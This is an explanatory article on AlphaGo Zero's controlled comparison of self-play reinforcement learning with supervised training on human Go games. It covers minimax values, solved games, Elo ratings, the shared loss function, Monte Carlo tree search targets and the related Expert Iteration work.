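# AlphaGo Zero's comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and what it shows about learned play

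## Go, optimal moves and two ways to train a network to play

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, presented it in October 2017. The program learned only from games it played against itself. For comparison, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in human games. The self-play network played much better than the human-trained one, although it was worse at predicting human moves. This result is harder to interpret than it looks, because nobody knows the best move in most Go positions. Other researchers soon ran a similar comparison in a much simpler game whose best moves are known from mathematics.

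### The game and its size

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, which is 19 by 19 in the standard game. Stones never move, but a connected chain of them comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) uses the Chinese rules for its computer proofs. Under these rules, each player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points in regions that only their stones border. White gets a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second, and if the komi includes half a point, the game cannot end in a tie. The superko rule forbids placing a stone that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The game involves no chance, and both players always have full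 information.

In principle a computer could work out such a game completely, but Go has too many possible lines of play. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, puts a typical game at around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each. That gives 250^150, or roughly 10^360, lines of play, far more than the estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

### The value of a position

Suppose for a moment that size is no problem. Every finished game has a result. Take a position one move before the end: if the player to move can reach a finished game that they win, the position is a win for them. Step back one more move and the same reasoning applies, with the other player choosing. Writing +1 for a Black win, −1 for a White win and 0 for a draw in games that allow one, the value v of a position s is:

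- the result itself, if the game is over;
- the largest v among the positions Black can move to, if it is Black's turn;
- the smallest v among the positions White can move to, if it is White's turn.

In game theory, the minimax value of a position is the result that follows if both sides play as well as possible from there on. An optimal move preserves this value for the player who makes it. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines a chess blunder as a move that worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it.

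A tiny game shows how this works. Black moves first and can choose A, B or C.

| Black's move | If White gives the first reply | If White gives the second reply | Value for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black has won | Black has won | win |
| B | Black has won | Black moves again: one move wins, the other loses | win |
| C | Black has won | White has won | loss |

Working backward from the end of the game shows which moves win. After B and White's second reply, the position is a win for Black, who is to move and has a winning choice. Both of White's replies to B therefore lead to wins for Black, so B wins. C loses because White will choose the second reply. The starting position is thus a win for Black, and A and B are both optimal, though B is harder to play because Black may still have to find the one right continuation. C is still an error even if White replies badly and Black goes on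 to win.

Every position has at least one optimal move, because a position's value comes from its best move. The number of optimal moves varies a great deal. Anderson and colleagues studied chess positions with at most six pieces on the board, taken from about 200 million amateur games and a million tournament games. Among positions where a blunder was possible, many had exactly one blunder, and many had exactly one correct move. The study excluded positions that were already lost. Every move in them loses, so every move is optimal by the definition, and a player would be scored as correct for any choice.

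The definition of an optimal move also depends on how the result is measured. Kharma and Schintke use Black's winning margin in points, so a move that turns a 20-point win into a 2-point win is an error. If only winning matters, as it did in AlphaGo's training, the same move is optimal.

### Solved games and oracles

Researchers call a game solved when they have worked out its value under best play. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024) sets out the three usual grades of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the value of the starting position, possibly without a strategy for achieving it. In Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board of hexagons, a short argument shows that the first player has a winning strategy without identifying it. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the starting value whatever the opponent does. A strong solution gives the value and the best play in every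 position that legal moves can reach.

Jonathan Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers in 2007, showing that perfect play leads to a draw. Hiroki Takizawa's *Othello is Solved* (2023) reports a weak solution of Othello, also a draw, though others have contested it. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four, now has a strong solution on its standard board. According to Markus Böck's *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025), only one of the seven opening moves wins for the first player, while two draw and four lose.

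A weak solution is of limited use for testing a learned player. It only has to cover positions that can arise when one side follows the solution's own strategy, and a learned player will soon reach positions outside that set. A tester wants an oracle, a solver or table that gives the exact value of every position it covers.

Some oracles are tables that researchers build by the backward calculation described above, starting from all the finished positions and filling in the values of earlier ones until none remain. Chess has such tables for positions with few pieces. A table for up to seven pieces takes more than a hundred terabytes, according to Anderson and colleagues, who used the six-piece version. To play from such a table, a program looks one move ahead and picks a move that leads to the best value. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) points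 out that in games where positions can recur, a program that always makes the same choice in a given position may circle forever among winning positions without winning.

Other oracles compute values on request. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses the solver MoHex for Hex on a 7-by-7 board, which has roughly 10^22 positions. MoHex finds the exact value of most of them in under a minute on average. It returns only win or loss, whereas the Connect Four solver in the same study also returns the distance to the end of the game. A quick win and a slow one are equally good if the oracle returns only win or loss, but may not be if it also returns distance, so the number of moves that count as best in a position can depend on the oracle.

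### How much of Go is solved

Very little is known about optimal play in Go, and only for small boards. Kharma and Schintke's proofs, from October 2026, reach boards of up to 30 intersections. On a 5 by 5 board, Black moves first and can take the whole board, winning by 25 points. Their solver proves this in about 16 minutes on six processor threads. On 5 by 6 the margin falls to 4. On 4 by 7 it depends on the rule about repetition. Black wins all 28 points under an older, simpler rule but only 12 under superko, so with a komi of 20.5, for example, the choice of rule decides who wins.

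The next square board, 6 by 6, is still unsolved. Extrapolating from the boards they solved, Kharma and Schintke estimate that solving it would take at least 10^14 search steps, or about 50 days on one of their machines, and they judge it out of reach "without a qualitative advance". Proofs grow about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. The full board has 331 more points than the largest solved ones. If the trend held that far, which nobody can check, a proof would be between 10^110 and 10^165 times as long.

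In 2015, a professional player published an analysis of 7-by-7 Go that some people describe as a weak solution. In the mailing-list discussion *7x7 Go is weakly solved*, one participant replied that strong players had made the same claim as early as 1989, and that such human results "were never really proofs in a strict sense". KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, has produced large collections of opening analysis for small boards. The page that hosts them describes the 7-by-7 collections as "possibly approaching optimal" and says 9 by 9 is much harder to analyze.

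Anderson and colleagues point out that chess programs beat every human but still cannot guarantee that the move they rank highest is best, so even their analysis is not an oracle. Such a program may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result. On the 19-by-19 Go board, this kind of fallible analysis is the best available, except in positions near the end of a game that someone can calculate to the finish.

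### Policy networks and value networks

A program that cannot calculate everything has to estimate how good its options are. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the classic design to the 1950s. That design combines a search that looks ahead through possible moves with an evaluation function that scores each position the search reaches. In AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero that beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, neural networks took over much of the estimating. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, and training changes those weights until the function's output is useful.

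AlphaGo had two kinds of neural network. A policy network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. A value network takes a position and gives one number, an estimate of who will win. Dean explains that this number would ideally be the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent, but no one has data on that. DeepMind instead trained the value network to predict the results of games that one of AlphaGo's policy networks played against itself. The estimate can therefore differ from the value under best play, because it predicts the result between two players who both make mistakes.

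The meaning of a policy probability also depends on how the network was trained. In the second game against Lee, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move astonished the commentators. The engineers found that the network trained on human games gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. That was an estimate of how likely a strong human was to play there, not of how good the move was.

### Copying answers and learning from results

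There are two basic ways to train a policy network, and DeepMind used both on AlphaGo, one after the other.

Supervised learning trains a network on examples that come with an answer. For AlphaGo, these were about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, each with the move the human chose. Each training step adjusts the network's weights to make the human's move more probable, by changing them in the direction that raises log p(a | s) for that move, where p(a | s) is the probability the network gives to move a in position s. Training does not use the game's result, so the network learns to copy a move even if the player went on to lose, and winning affects what it learns only because the people it copies were trying to win.

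Reinforcement learning needs no answers to copy, because the network plays games and training adjusts its weights to raise the expected result. AlphaGo used a basic method called REINFORCE, which takes the same step as above with two changes. The move is the one the network itself played, and the step is multiplied by the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move the network made therefore becomes more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. This is crude, since a won game can contain terrible moves, but over very many games a bad move appears more often in losses, so its probability falls.

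The network also needs an opponent, which in self-play is the program itself or an earlier version of it. AlphaGo's policy network played more than a million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. In self-play, only computing power limits the number of games, and the opponent improves along with the network. This training raises the network's expected result against those opponents, but an optimal move has to work against a perfect opponent, and neither method trains for that directly.

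AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. It also changed the self-play training so that the network's policy output learns to match the result of a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations, so in that respect its training resembles copying an answer.

### Two ways to score a player

Move accuracy is the share of positions in which a player's choice matches a reference move. The figure means little unless one knows where the reference moves come from, because a network can match human players often and a solver rarely, or the reverse. Even a perfect reference can mark good moves as wrong if it lists only one move per position. In the small game above, if the listed move is B, a player who chooses A scores zero even though A is just as good.

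Playing strength is how often a player wins against stated opponents under stated conditions. The usual way to express it is the Elo rating, a number that comes from a player's past results. If player 1 has rating R1 and player 2 has rating R2, the formula predicts an average score for player 1, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R1 − R2)/400)).

The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Equal ratings give 0.5. A 400-point rating lead gives 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 0.91, so the stronger player should collect about 91 points from 100 games.

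The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate a rating gap from results. Dean reports that after supervised learning alone, AlphaGo's policy network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program that does not use deep learning. That puts the network about 363 points below Pachi. After reinforcement learning it won 85%, which puts it about 301 points above. By this measure, self-play added about 660 points to a network that had already learned from humans. Both results come from games against one opponent, so they do not show how the two versions would perform against each other or against a professional. The policy network also chose its moves without search in these games, whereas the program that beat Lee combined its networks with search and was far stronger.

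## What AlphaGo Zero compared and what it found

AlphaGo Zero became famous for beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. This result is poor evidence about self-play in particular, because the two programs differed in many other ways. Besides starting from human games, the older program had separate policy and value networks, used human-designed features of the position as input, and judged positions partly by playing fast, rough games to the end.

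Network design alone can make a large difference to playing strength. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million stored self-play games, gave them the same search, and rated them at 5 seconds a move. Switching from AlphaGo's type of layers to AlphaGo Zero's added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. DeepMind therefore had to keep the design fixed to compare self-play with human data, so it trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games.

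### Two training runs with one design

Both networks are stacks of 20 residual blocks. A residual block is a short series of layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Each network takes in the stones on the board now and at the seven previous steps, plus whose turn it is. It outputs p, a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing, and v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

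The self-play network started from random weights. Over about three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself, choosing each move with a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that is new to the search, which the network then evaluates. The network was trained during self-play, in 700,000 steps of 2,048 positions each, drawn from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 steps, the updated network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network in generating new games.

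The human-trained network also trained for three days, using amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. The 2017 paper does not give the size of this set, but DeepMind had used games from the same server for the first AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the earlier set came from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, which are high amateur grades. More than a third were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board.

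Both runs adjusted the weights to reduce the same measure of error, apart from one coefficient, w. For a position with the result z, again +1 or −1 and seen from the side of the player to move, the error is

w(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term grows when the network misjudges who will win. The second term, a sum over all moves a, grows when the network gives low probability to moves with high probability in the training target π. The third keeps the weights θ small, with c set to 0.0001. In self-play, π holds the search probabilities, which are each move's share of the tree search's visits. For the human games, DeepMind set π to 1 for the move the human played and 0 for every other move, so an equally good move counted as wrong if the human hadn't played it.

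The coefficient w, which weights the result term in the loss, was 1 for self-play and 0.01 for human games. Suppose the network gives the human's move a probability of 0.5 and estimates v = 0.2 for a player who went on to lose. The move term is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The result term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, which becomes about 0.014 when multiplied by 0.01. The network trained on human games therefore learned mostly from the players' moves and only a little from who won.

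DeepMind used the low weight to keep the network from memorizing game results. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result, and in 2016 a value network trained on whole KGS games memorized the results instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the games it trained on and 0.37 on other games. In 2017, with the low weight and one network predicting both moves and results, the errors were 0.177 and 0.185.

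The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also differed. It started at 0.1 for the human-trained network and 0.01 for the self-play network. Both rates had fallen to 0.0001 after 600,000 steps, and the human-trained network's rate fell again to 0.00001 after 700,000.

### Predicting human moves

DeepMind tested both networks on professional games from GoKifu, an online collection that neither had trained on. The networks predicted moves without search, and a prediction counted as correct if the network gave its highest probability to the move the professional played. The table also includes a larger self-play network with 40 blocks, which DeepMind trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

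| Measure | Human-trained, 20 blocks | Self-play, 20 blocks | Self-play, 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move accuracy on KGS test games (reference: amateurs' moves) | 60.4% | – | – |
| Move accuracy on GoKifu games (reference: professionals' moves) | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting results of GoKifu games (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network correctly predicted a record 60.4% of human moves in KGS games. A network of the older design had managed 55.9% in 2016. On professional games, the human-trained network's accuracy fell to 54.3%, still 5.3 percentage points above the self-play network's. In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) examined plots of both networks' training and found that the human-trained one predicted human moves more accurately at every stage.

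The self-play network's first choice matched the professional's move 49.0% of the time, even though it had never seen a human game and a typical position offers a couple of hundred legal moves. The larger self-play network matched professionals' moves slightly more often than the smaller one, although it was a much stronger player. The two networks differed in both size and training time, so the cause of the closer match is unclear.

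Among networks trained on human games, those that predicted human moves better had also played better. In 2016, Silver and colleagues compared policy networks of different sizes by having them play without search against the standard version, which predicted 55.4% of moves correctly in KGS test games. A larger network with 55.9% accuracy won 67% of its games, and a smaller one with 54.6% won 36%. Based on those results, a lead of 5.3 points in accuracy should have meant a large advantage in play.

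Even then, the relation between accuracy and playing strength had depended on whether the networks used search. Averaging the larger network's output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its accuracy to 57.0%, and without search it won 69% of games against the standard network. But it took more than ten times as long to evaluate a position, and when both networks played with AlphaGo's search, it won 5%.

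### Predicting who wins

DeepMind scored the value output by the squared error between the game's result z and the network's prediction v, divided by 4 to give a range from 0 to 1. This equals the squared difference between the predicted winning probability, (v + 1)/2, and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A network that gave both players a 50% chance in every position would score 0.25. The human-trained network's 0.207 is therefore a modest improvement on that baseline, and the self-play network's 0.177 is a larger one. Some error is unavoidable because many games are still undecided when the network makes its prediction.

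The preprint's table of final errors shows that supervised learning was worse than self-play at predicting game outcomes, but in the main text Silver and colleagues write that supervised learning "was better at predicting the outcome of human professional games". They may be describing the early part of training, since the same sentence mentions supervised learning's better initial performance. As Klein reads the plot of these errors during training, the human-trained network predicted results better at first, and the self-play network overtook it after about 15 hours.

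The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at predicting which player would win. Its training gave little weight to game results, which may partly explain why it was worse at predicting winners. Error in predicting winners is also not a simple measure of strength, since the stronger 40-block network had a slightly higher error than the 20-block one. This is possibly because a self-play network learns to predict games between two copies of a very strong program, whereas a professional may still lose from a winning position.

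### Playing strength

To compare the networks' strength, DeepMind combined each one with tree search and allowed 0.4 seconds a move. It rated the players using games between successive versions of AlphaGo Zero and games against other programs with known ratings.

The human-trained player improved very quickly and led at first. Silver and colleagues write that the self-play player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training, though they give no match score. Klein puts the point where their plotted ratings cross at about 20 hours. The human-trained player levelled off after about 40 hours, while the self-play player kept improving until the end of the run.

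The final ratings in this comparison appear only as curves, so the gap has to be estimated from a plot. Klein reads about 3,500 for the human-trained player and over 4,000 for the self-play player. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* also gives a rating of more than 4,000 after three days. The gap is therefore about 500 points or somewhat more. By the Elo formula, a player with a 500-point lead should win about 95 of 100 games.

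That conversion is rough, and the reading is only one reason. Ratings from games among AlphaGo versions alone came out "unrealistically high", so DeepMind included AlphaGo's matches against two human professionals when it rated the finished programs. It is much more certain which of the two players is stronger than by how much. The human-trained player was not weak, either. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, is rated 3,144 on DeepMind's scale, although that figure comes from a separate tournament with 5 seconds a move.

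The accuracy figures measure the networks alone, but the ratings measure them playing with search, which makes a player much stronger. DeepMind rated the 40-block network at 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and at 5,185 when it searched for 5 seconds a move. Silver and colleagues give no ratings without search for the two 20-block networks, so their experiment does not show which of those would win if neither used search.

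Adding search can change which of two networks plays better, as it did with the first AlphaGo in 2016. Without search, the policy network trained further by self-play won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated humans. In the full program, which used search, the imitating version worked better. Silver and colleagues suggested that humans choose a varied set of promising moves, which gives a search more to examine, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. That explanation may not apply to AlphaGo Zero, because its network learns from search probabilities.

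Search also uses both of a network's outputs. It uses the move probabilities to focus on promising lines and the value estimates to evaluate the resulting positions. Some of the self-play player's advantage may therefore come from more accurate value estimates rather than better move probabilities.

DeepMind's comparison of network designs fits this explanation. Merging the policy and value networks slightly lowered accuracy in predicting professional moves, but it also reduced the error in predicting game results and raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points. Part of the gain came from speed, since one network takes less computation to run than two. Silver and colleagues thought the more important reason was that learning both tasks together gave the network a more generally useful representation of the position.

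### What DeepMind concluded

DeepMind's practical conclusion was that pure reinforcement learning needs "just a few more hours to train" than learning from expert data and ends up much stronger. This is elapsed time, during which the self-play run also had to generate all of its own games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a blog post for a general audience, Silver and Hassabis (2017) drew a more speculative conclusion, that the program was powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

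In *A big step for AI*, a commentary published in *Nature* with the paper, the computer scientist Singh took the results as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce far stronger AI systems than methods that rely on human expertise. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos was more cautious. He told Axios (*New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017) that it was unclear how far the method would carry over to other problems, and pointed out that the program had needed vastly more games than Lee Sedol had played to become a champion.

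The controlled comparison supports a narrower claim than Singh's. With this network, this search and three days of training, self-play produced a stronger Go player than training on a collection of amateur games did. Copying amateurs limited the human-trained network, but human knowledge of Go may not have the same limits.

Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different" from human play, because the self-play player matched human moves less often than the human-trained one and still won. The accuracy figures are weak support for this. The human-trained network disagreed with the professional in 45.7% of positions, and the self-play network in 51.0%. A difference of that size could come from many small preferences between moves that are about equally good.

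AlphaGo Zero's games resembled human play in some ways and differed in others. During training it discovered five of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but it later came to prefer variations that had been unknown. After 3 hours it focused on capturing stones, much as human beginners do, and by 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It learned ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only much later, although they are among the first things human players learn.

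Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association, writing alongside Singh, found that the program's openings and endgames had converged on human ones, which suggested to them that centuries of human play had been on roughly the right track. But they called some of its middle-game judgments "truly mysterious".

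## The training target: human moves and search results

Both of DeepMind's networks learned by matching stored targets, which were amateurs' moves for one network and the results of AlphaGo Zero's own tree search for the other.

### One loss for both networks

Training reduced the same measure of error, or loss, for both networks. Silver and colleagues write it for a single position as

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

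Here z is the game's result, v is the network's prediction of that result, p is the network's move probabilities, and π is the move target. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The product π·log p is the sum of each entry of π times the logarithm of the matching entry of p. For human games, the first term was multiplied by 0.01.

The middle term is smallest when p equals π. A network can't match every answer exactly, though, because many similar positions in its training data have different answers, so the best it can do is match their average. If 60% of amateurs choose a certain move in a certain kind of position, the network with the lowest loss gives that move a probability of 0.6. The human-trained network therefore learns how popular each move is and gives the most popular one the highest probability. That move may well be better than a typical amateur's, since a blunder that few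 players make gets little probability.

### How tree search produces a target

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions whose root is the current position. The name dates from older programs that judged positions by playing random games to the end. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, says the name has stuck but is a misnomer, because AlphaGo Zero's search plays no random games.

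For each move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores four numbers. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move, N(s, a) counts how many simulations have taken it, W(s, a) is the sum of the evaluations those simulations returned, and Q(s, a) = W/N is their average. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), until it reaches a position that is new to the tree.
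2. **Expansion.** It adds the new position, setting N, W and Q to zero for every legal move there.
3. **Evaluation.** It runs the network once on the new position, after rotating or reflecting the board at random. The network's move probabilities become the P values for the new moves, and v becomes the evaluation of the position.
4. **Backup.** It goes back along the path to the root, adding 1 to N and the evaluation to W for each move it took, and recalculates Q. The evaluation changes sign at every step, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

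The bonus U in the selection step comes from the PUCT formula:

U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The sum runs over all moves b from the same position, and the constant c_puct sets the size of the bonus. A move that the network gives a high probability starts with a large bonus, which shrinks as the move collects visits. Early simulations therefore mostly follow the network's probabilities, and later ones depend more on the results of the search.

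After 1,600 simulations, the program turns the visit counts at the root into search probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly π favors the most visited move. At τ = 1, π is each move's share of the visits, and for the first 30 moves of a self-play game the program draws its move at random in those proportions. After that it lowers τ almost to zero and plays the most visited move. Taken literally, the formula would also turn the stored target into a single move from that point on, but Wu describes the target in AlphaZero, DeepMind's later version for Go, chess and shogi, as the full distribution of visits.

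Self-play also needs a way to discover moves that the network underrates. At the root, the program replaces P with a mixture of 75% network probability and 25% random noise, so that the search may try any legal move. The search can still drop a move if its evaluations are poor.

### One position with two targets

In an invented position with three legal moves, the network gives the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A human played the first of these moves. A search of the same position returns probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05.

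The network's last layer computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. With softmax, the usual conversion, the gradient of the loss's middle term with respect to the scores is p − π. Training moves each score against its gradient, so a move's score rises if its p − π is negative and falls if it is positive.

| | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
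| Network's probabilities p | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Human target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p − human target | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Search target | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| p − search target | +0.35 | −0.40 | +0.05 |

The human target raises the probability of the first move and lowers that of the second, while the search target does the reverse. Both lower the third. If training subtracted the whole gradient from the scores, a far bigger step than DeepMind used, the human target would raise the first move's probability from 0.60 to about 0.74. The search target would lower it to 0.44 and raise the second move's to 0.46, making the second move the network's first choice.

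None of this shows which move is better. If both of the first two moves keep a win with best play, the two targets push the network in opposite directions over a choice that doesn't affect the result. The human target is also harsher, because it treats the second move exactly like the third, even if the second is nearly as good as the first and the third loses the game.

Small differences in evaluation can produce the search target in the table. Suppose c_puct is 1, there is no noise, and the average evaluations Q settle at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.11. After 1,600 simulations, the three moves will have about 400, 1,120 and 80 visits. At those counts the bonuses U are 0.060, 0.011 and 0.049, so Q + U is about 0.16 for every move. The search always chooses the move with the highest total, which keeps the totals nearly equal. An advantage of 0.05 in Q is only a 2.5 percentage point difference in the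 chance of winning, but it raises the second move's probability from 0.30 to 0.70.

If the three Q values had been equal, the visits would have settled in proportion to P, and the search would have returned the network's move probabilities unchanged. A self-play network can therefore keep an arbitrary bias toward one of several equally good moves, because the search does not correct it.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out the general rule. The visit shares approximate the list of probabilities y that maximizes

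Σ_a Q(a)·y(a) − λ·KL(P, y),

where KL is a standard measure of how far y departs from the network's probabilities P. The factor λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. A short search therefore stays close to the network, and a long one relies more on the evaluations.

### Why search usually improves on the network, and how the gains add up

A network rates a move from the current position alone, whereas a search also examines the replies. According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), search typically corrects the network by finding that a promising move allows a strong reply or that a less obvious move leads to better positions. For the 40-block network, search added more than 2,000 Elo points.

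In reinforcement learning, a way of playing is called a policy. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines policy improvement as a change that lowers the expected result in no position and raises it in at least one. Policy iteration, a method from the 1960s, alternates this with policy evaluation, which estimates the expected results under the current policy. In AlphaGo Zero, search improves the policy, and self-play games evaluate the improved policy, since their results z show how often the searching player wins from each kind of position. Training then stores the improved policy and its evaluation in the network, which the next search uses as its starting point.

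In the invented position, suppose training moves the network all the way to the search target of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. If the next search arrives at the same Q values, it would return about 0.09, 0.89 and 0.02. The search target therefore keeps changing during training, while the human target stays fixed. If the second move really is better, the network soon plays it almost always. If the evaluations are wrong, repeated search and training strengthen the mistake until later game results or deeper searches change the evaluations.

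*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee of improvement assumes exact values for the moves, and that a better score by approximate values need not mean better play. Oren and colleagues prove that their own update rule converges to optimal play in problems of finite size, but only if the errors in evaluation shrink to zero, which nobody has shown for AlphaGo Zero.

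Even exact values may not help if the search is short. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give an example with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so sampling a move from the network earns 0.2 on average. A search that examines only the two most probable moves and picks the better one misses the third move and earns 0, which is worse than no search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations to choose among at most 362 moves, and Danihelka and colleagues found that its method works well when simulations are plentiful. Grill and colleagues add that visit shares are coarse after a short search, and that a good move discovered late may need many more visits before the shares reflect it.

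### Supervised training on search results

DeepMind's test of four network designs makes the comparison between supervised and reinforcement learning harder to state. All four networks learned from the same stored games, the final 2 million of an earlier self-play run, and generated none of their own. This is supervised learning by any ordinary definition, but the networks learned to predict the move probabilities from AlphaGo Zero's search and the results of its games against itself.

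| | Human-trained network | Networks in the design test | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | KGS games | final 2 million games of an earlier self-play run | latest 500,000 self-play games |
| Move target | the human's move | search probabilities | search probabilities |
| Weight on the game's result | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| New games during training | no | no | yes |

The middle column shares its training procedure with the left column and its training target with the right one. Asking which method is better therefore means asking both which answers are better to learn from and how to obtain them. DeepMind's main comparison changed both the answers and the way they were obtained.

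The design test doesn't separate the two effects, because Silver and colleagues report only how its four networks compared with one another, not how they compared with the human-trained network. A cleaner test would run AlphaGo Zero's search on the KGS positions and train a network on the results, without generating new games. This would change the moves the network learns to match but keep the same positions and training procedure. Silver and colleagues don't describe such a test.

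Still, the experiment makes it hard to attribute the human-trained network's weakness to supervised learning in general, because self-play training also consists of matching stored answers. Self-play differs in that it produces answers nobody had before. Once those answers exist, another network can learn from them without playing any games.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Master began with supervised learning from human games and then trained with the same self-play algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top professionals 60–0 online and reached a rating of 4,858. The 40-block AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 and beat Master 89–11 in a match. Starting from human moves evidently didn't keep Master at amateur level once search results replaced those moves as the training target. It is unclear whether the human start explains the gap between the two programs, because Master also used human-designed features and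 rollouts (fast games played to the end).

### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber at University College London independently developed the same training loop. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), they called it Expert Iteration and tested it on a 9-by-9 Hex board. A tree search, the "expert", chooses moves in a set of positions, and a neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate it. The apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats. They presented this as an extension of imitation learning to problems where no good expert exists at the start. Their first version appeared after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before the journal published it.

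The Hex experiments include a comparison, missing from DeepMind's, that varies only the form of the training target. Anthony and colleagues ran an ordinary tree search of 10,000 simulations in each of 100,000 positions and trained two networks on the results. One was trained to match only the move the search chose, and the other to match each move's share of the visits.

The network trained on single moves failed to predict the search's choice in 47.0% of positions, and the one trained on visit shares failed in 47.7%. Yet the second was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13, which gives it an expected score of about 57% against the first. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to visit shares reflecting how much a choice matters. Where two moves are about equally good, the visits split and a wrong prediction adds little to the loss, so training concentrates on positions where one move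 stands out. The difference in accuracy is small, but the result shows that a network can play better without predicting the search's moves more accurately.

With another 300,000 positions, the visit-share network gained 120 points. Without any search of its own, it about equaled the search it had learned from, winning 87 of 162 games. The large gain came when Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide a new search, which won 97% of its games against the original. The original search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

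"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" compared Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, the method the first AlphaGo used in self-play, starting both from the same network. Expert Iteration learned faster and produced stronger players. The paper attributes this to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the network from adapting too closely to its current opponent. The final Expert Iteration program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both used 10,000 simulations.

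AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as the Hex program. Its value target also came from games played with search, whereas the Hex program's came from games played by the network alone.

### Newer search-derived targets

Later programs stopped using raw visit counts as the target. Wu found that random noise at the root often led to searches too shallow to reveal a good move, so KataGo guarantees a minimum number of visits to each root move it tries. The minimum is √(2·P·N), where P is the move's probability and N is the total number of visits so far. A move with a probability of 0.01 gets at least 4 of 800 visits. Most such moves are bad, so KataGo removes from the target any visits that the search would not have made given its final evaluations.

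Danihelka and colleagues dropped visit counts from the target. Their method takes the network's raw scores, adds an amount that rises with each move's estimated value, and converts the sums into probabilities. A move that the search never visited gets the position's average value, so the search counts neither for nor against it. The method matched the previous state of the art in Go, chess and Atari games and was clearly better when the search had few simulations.

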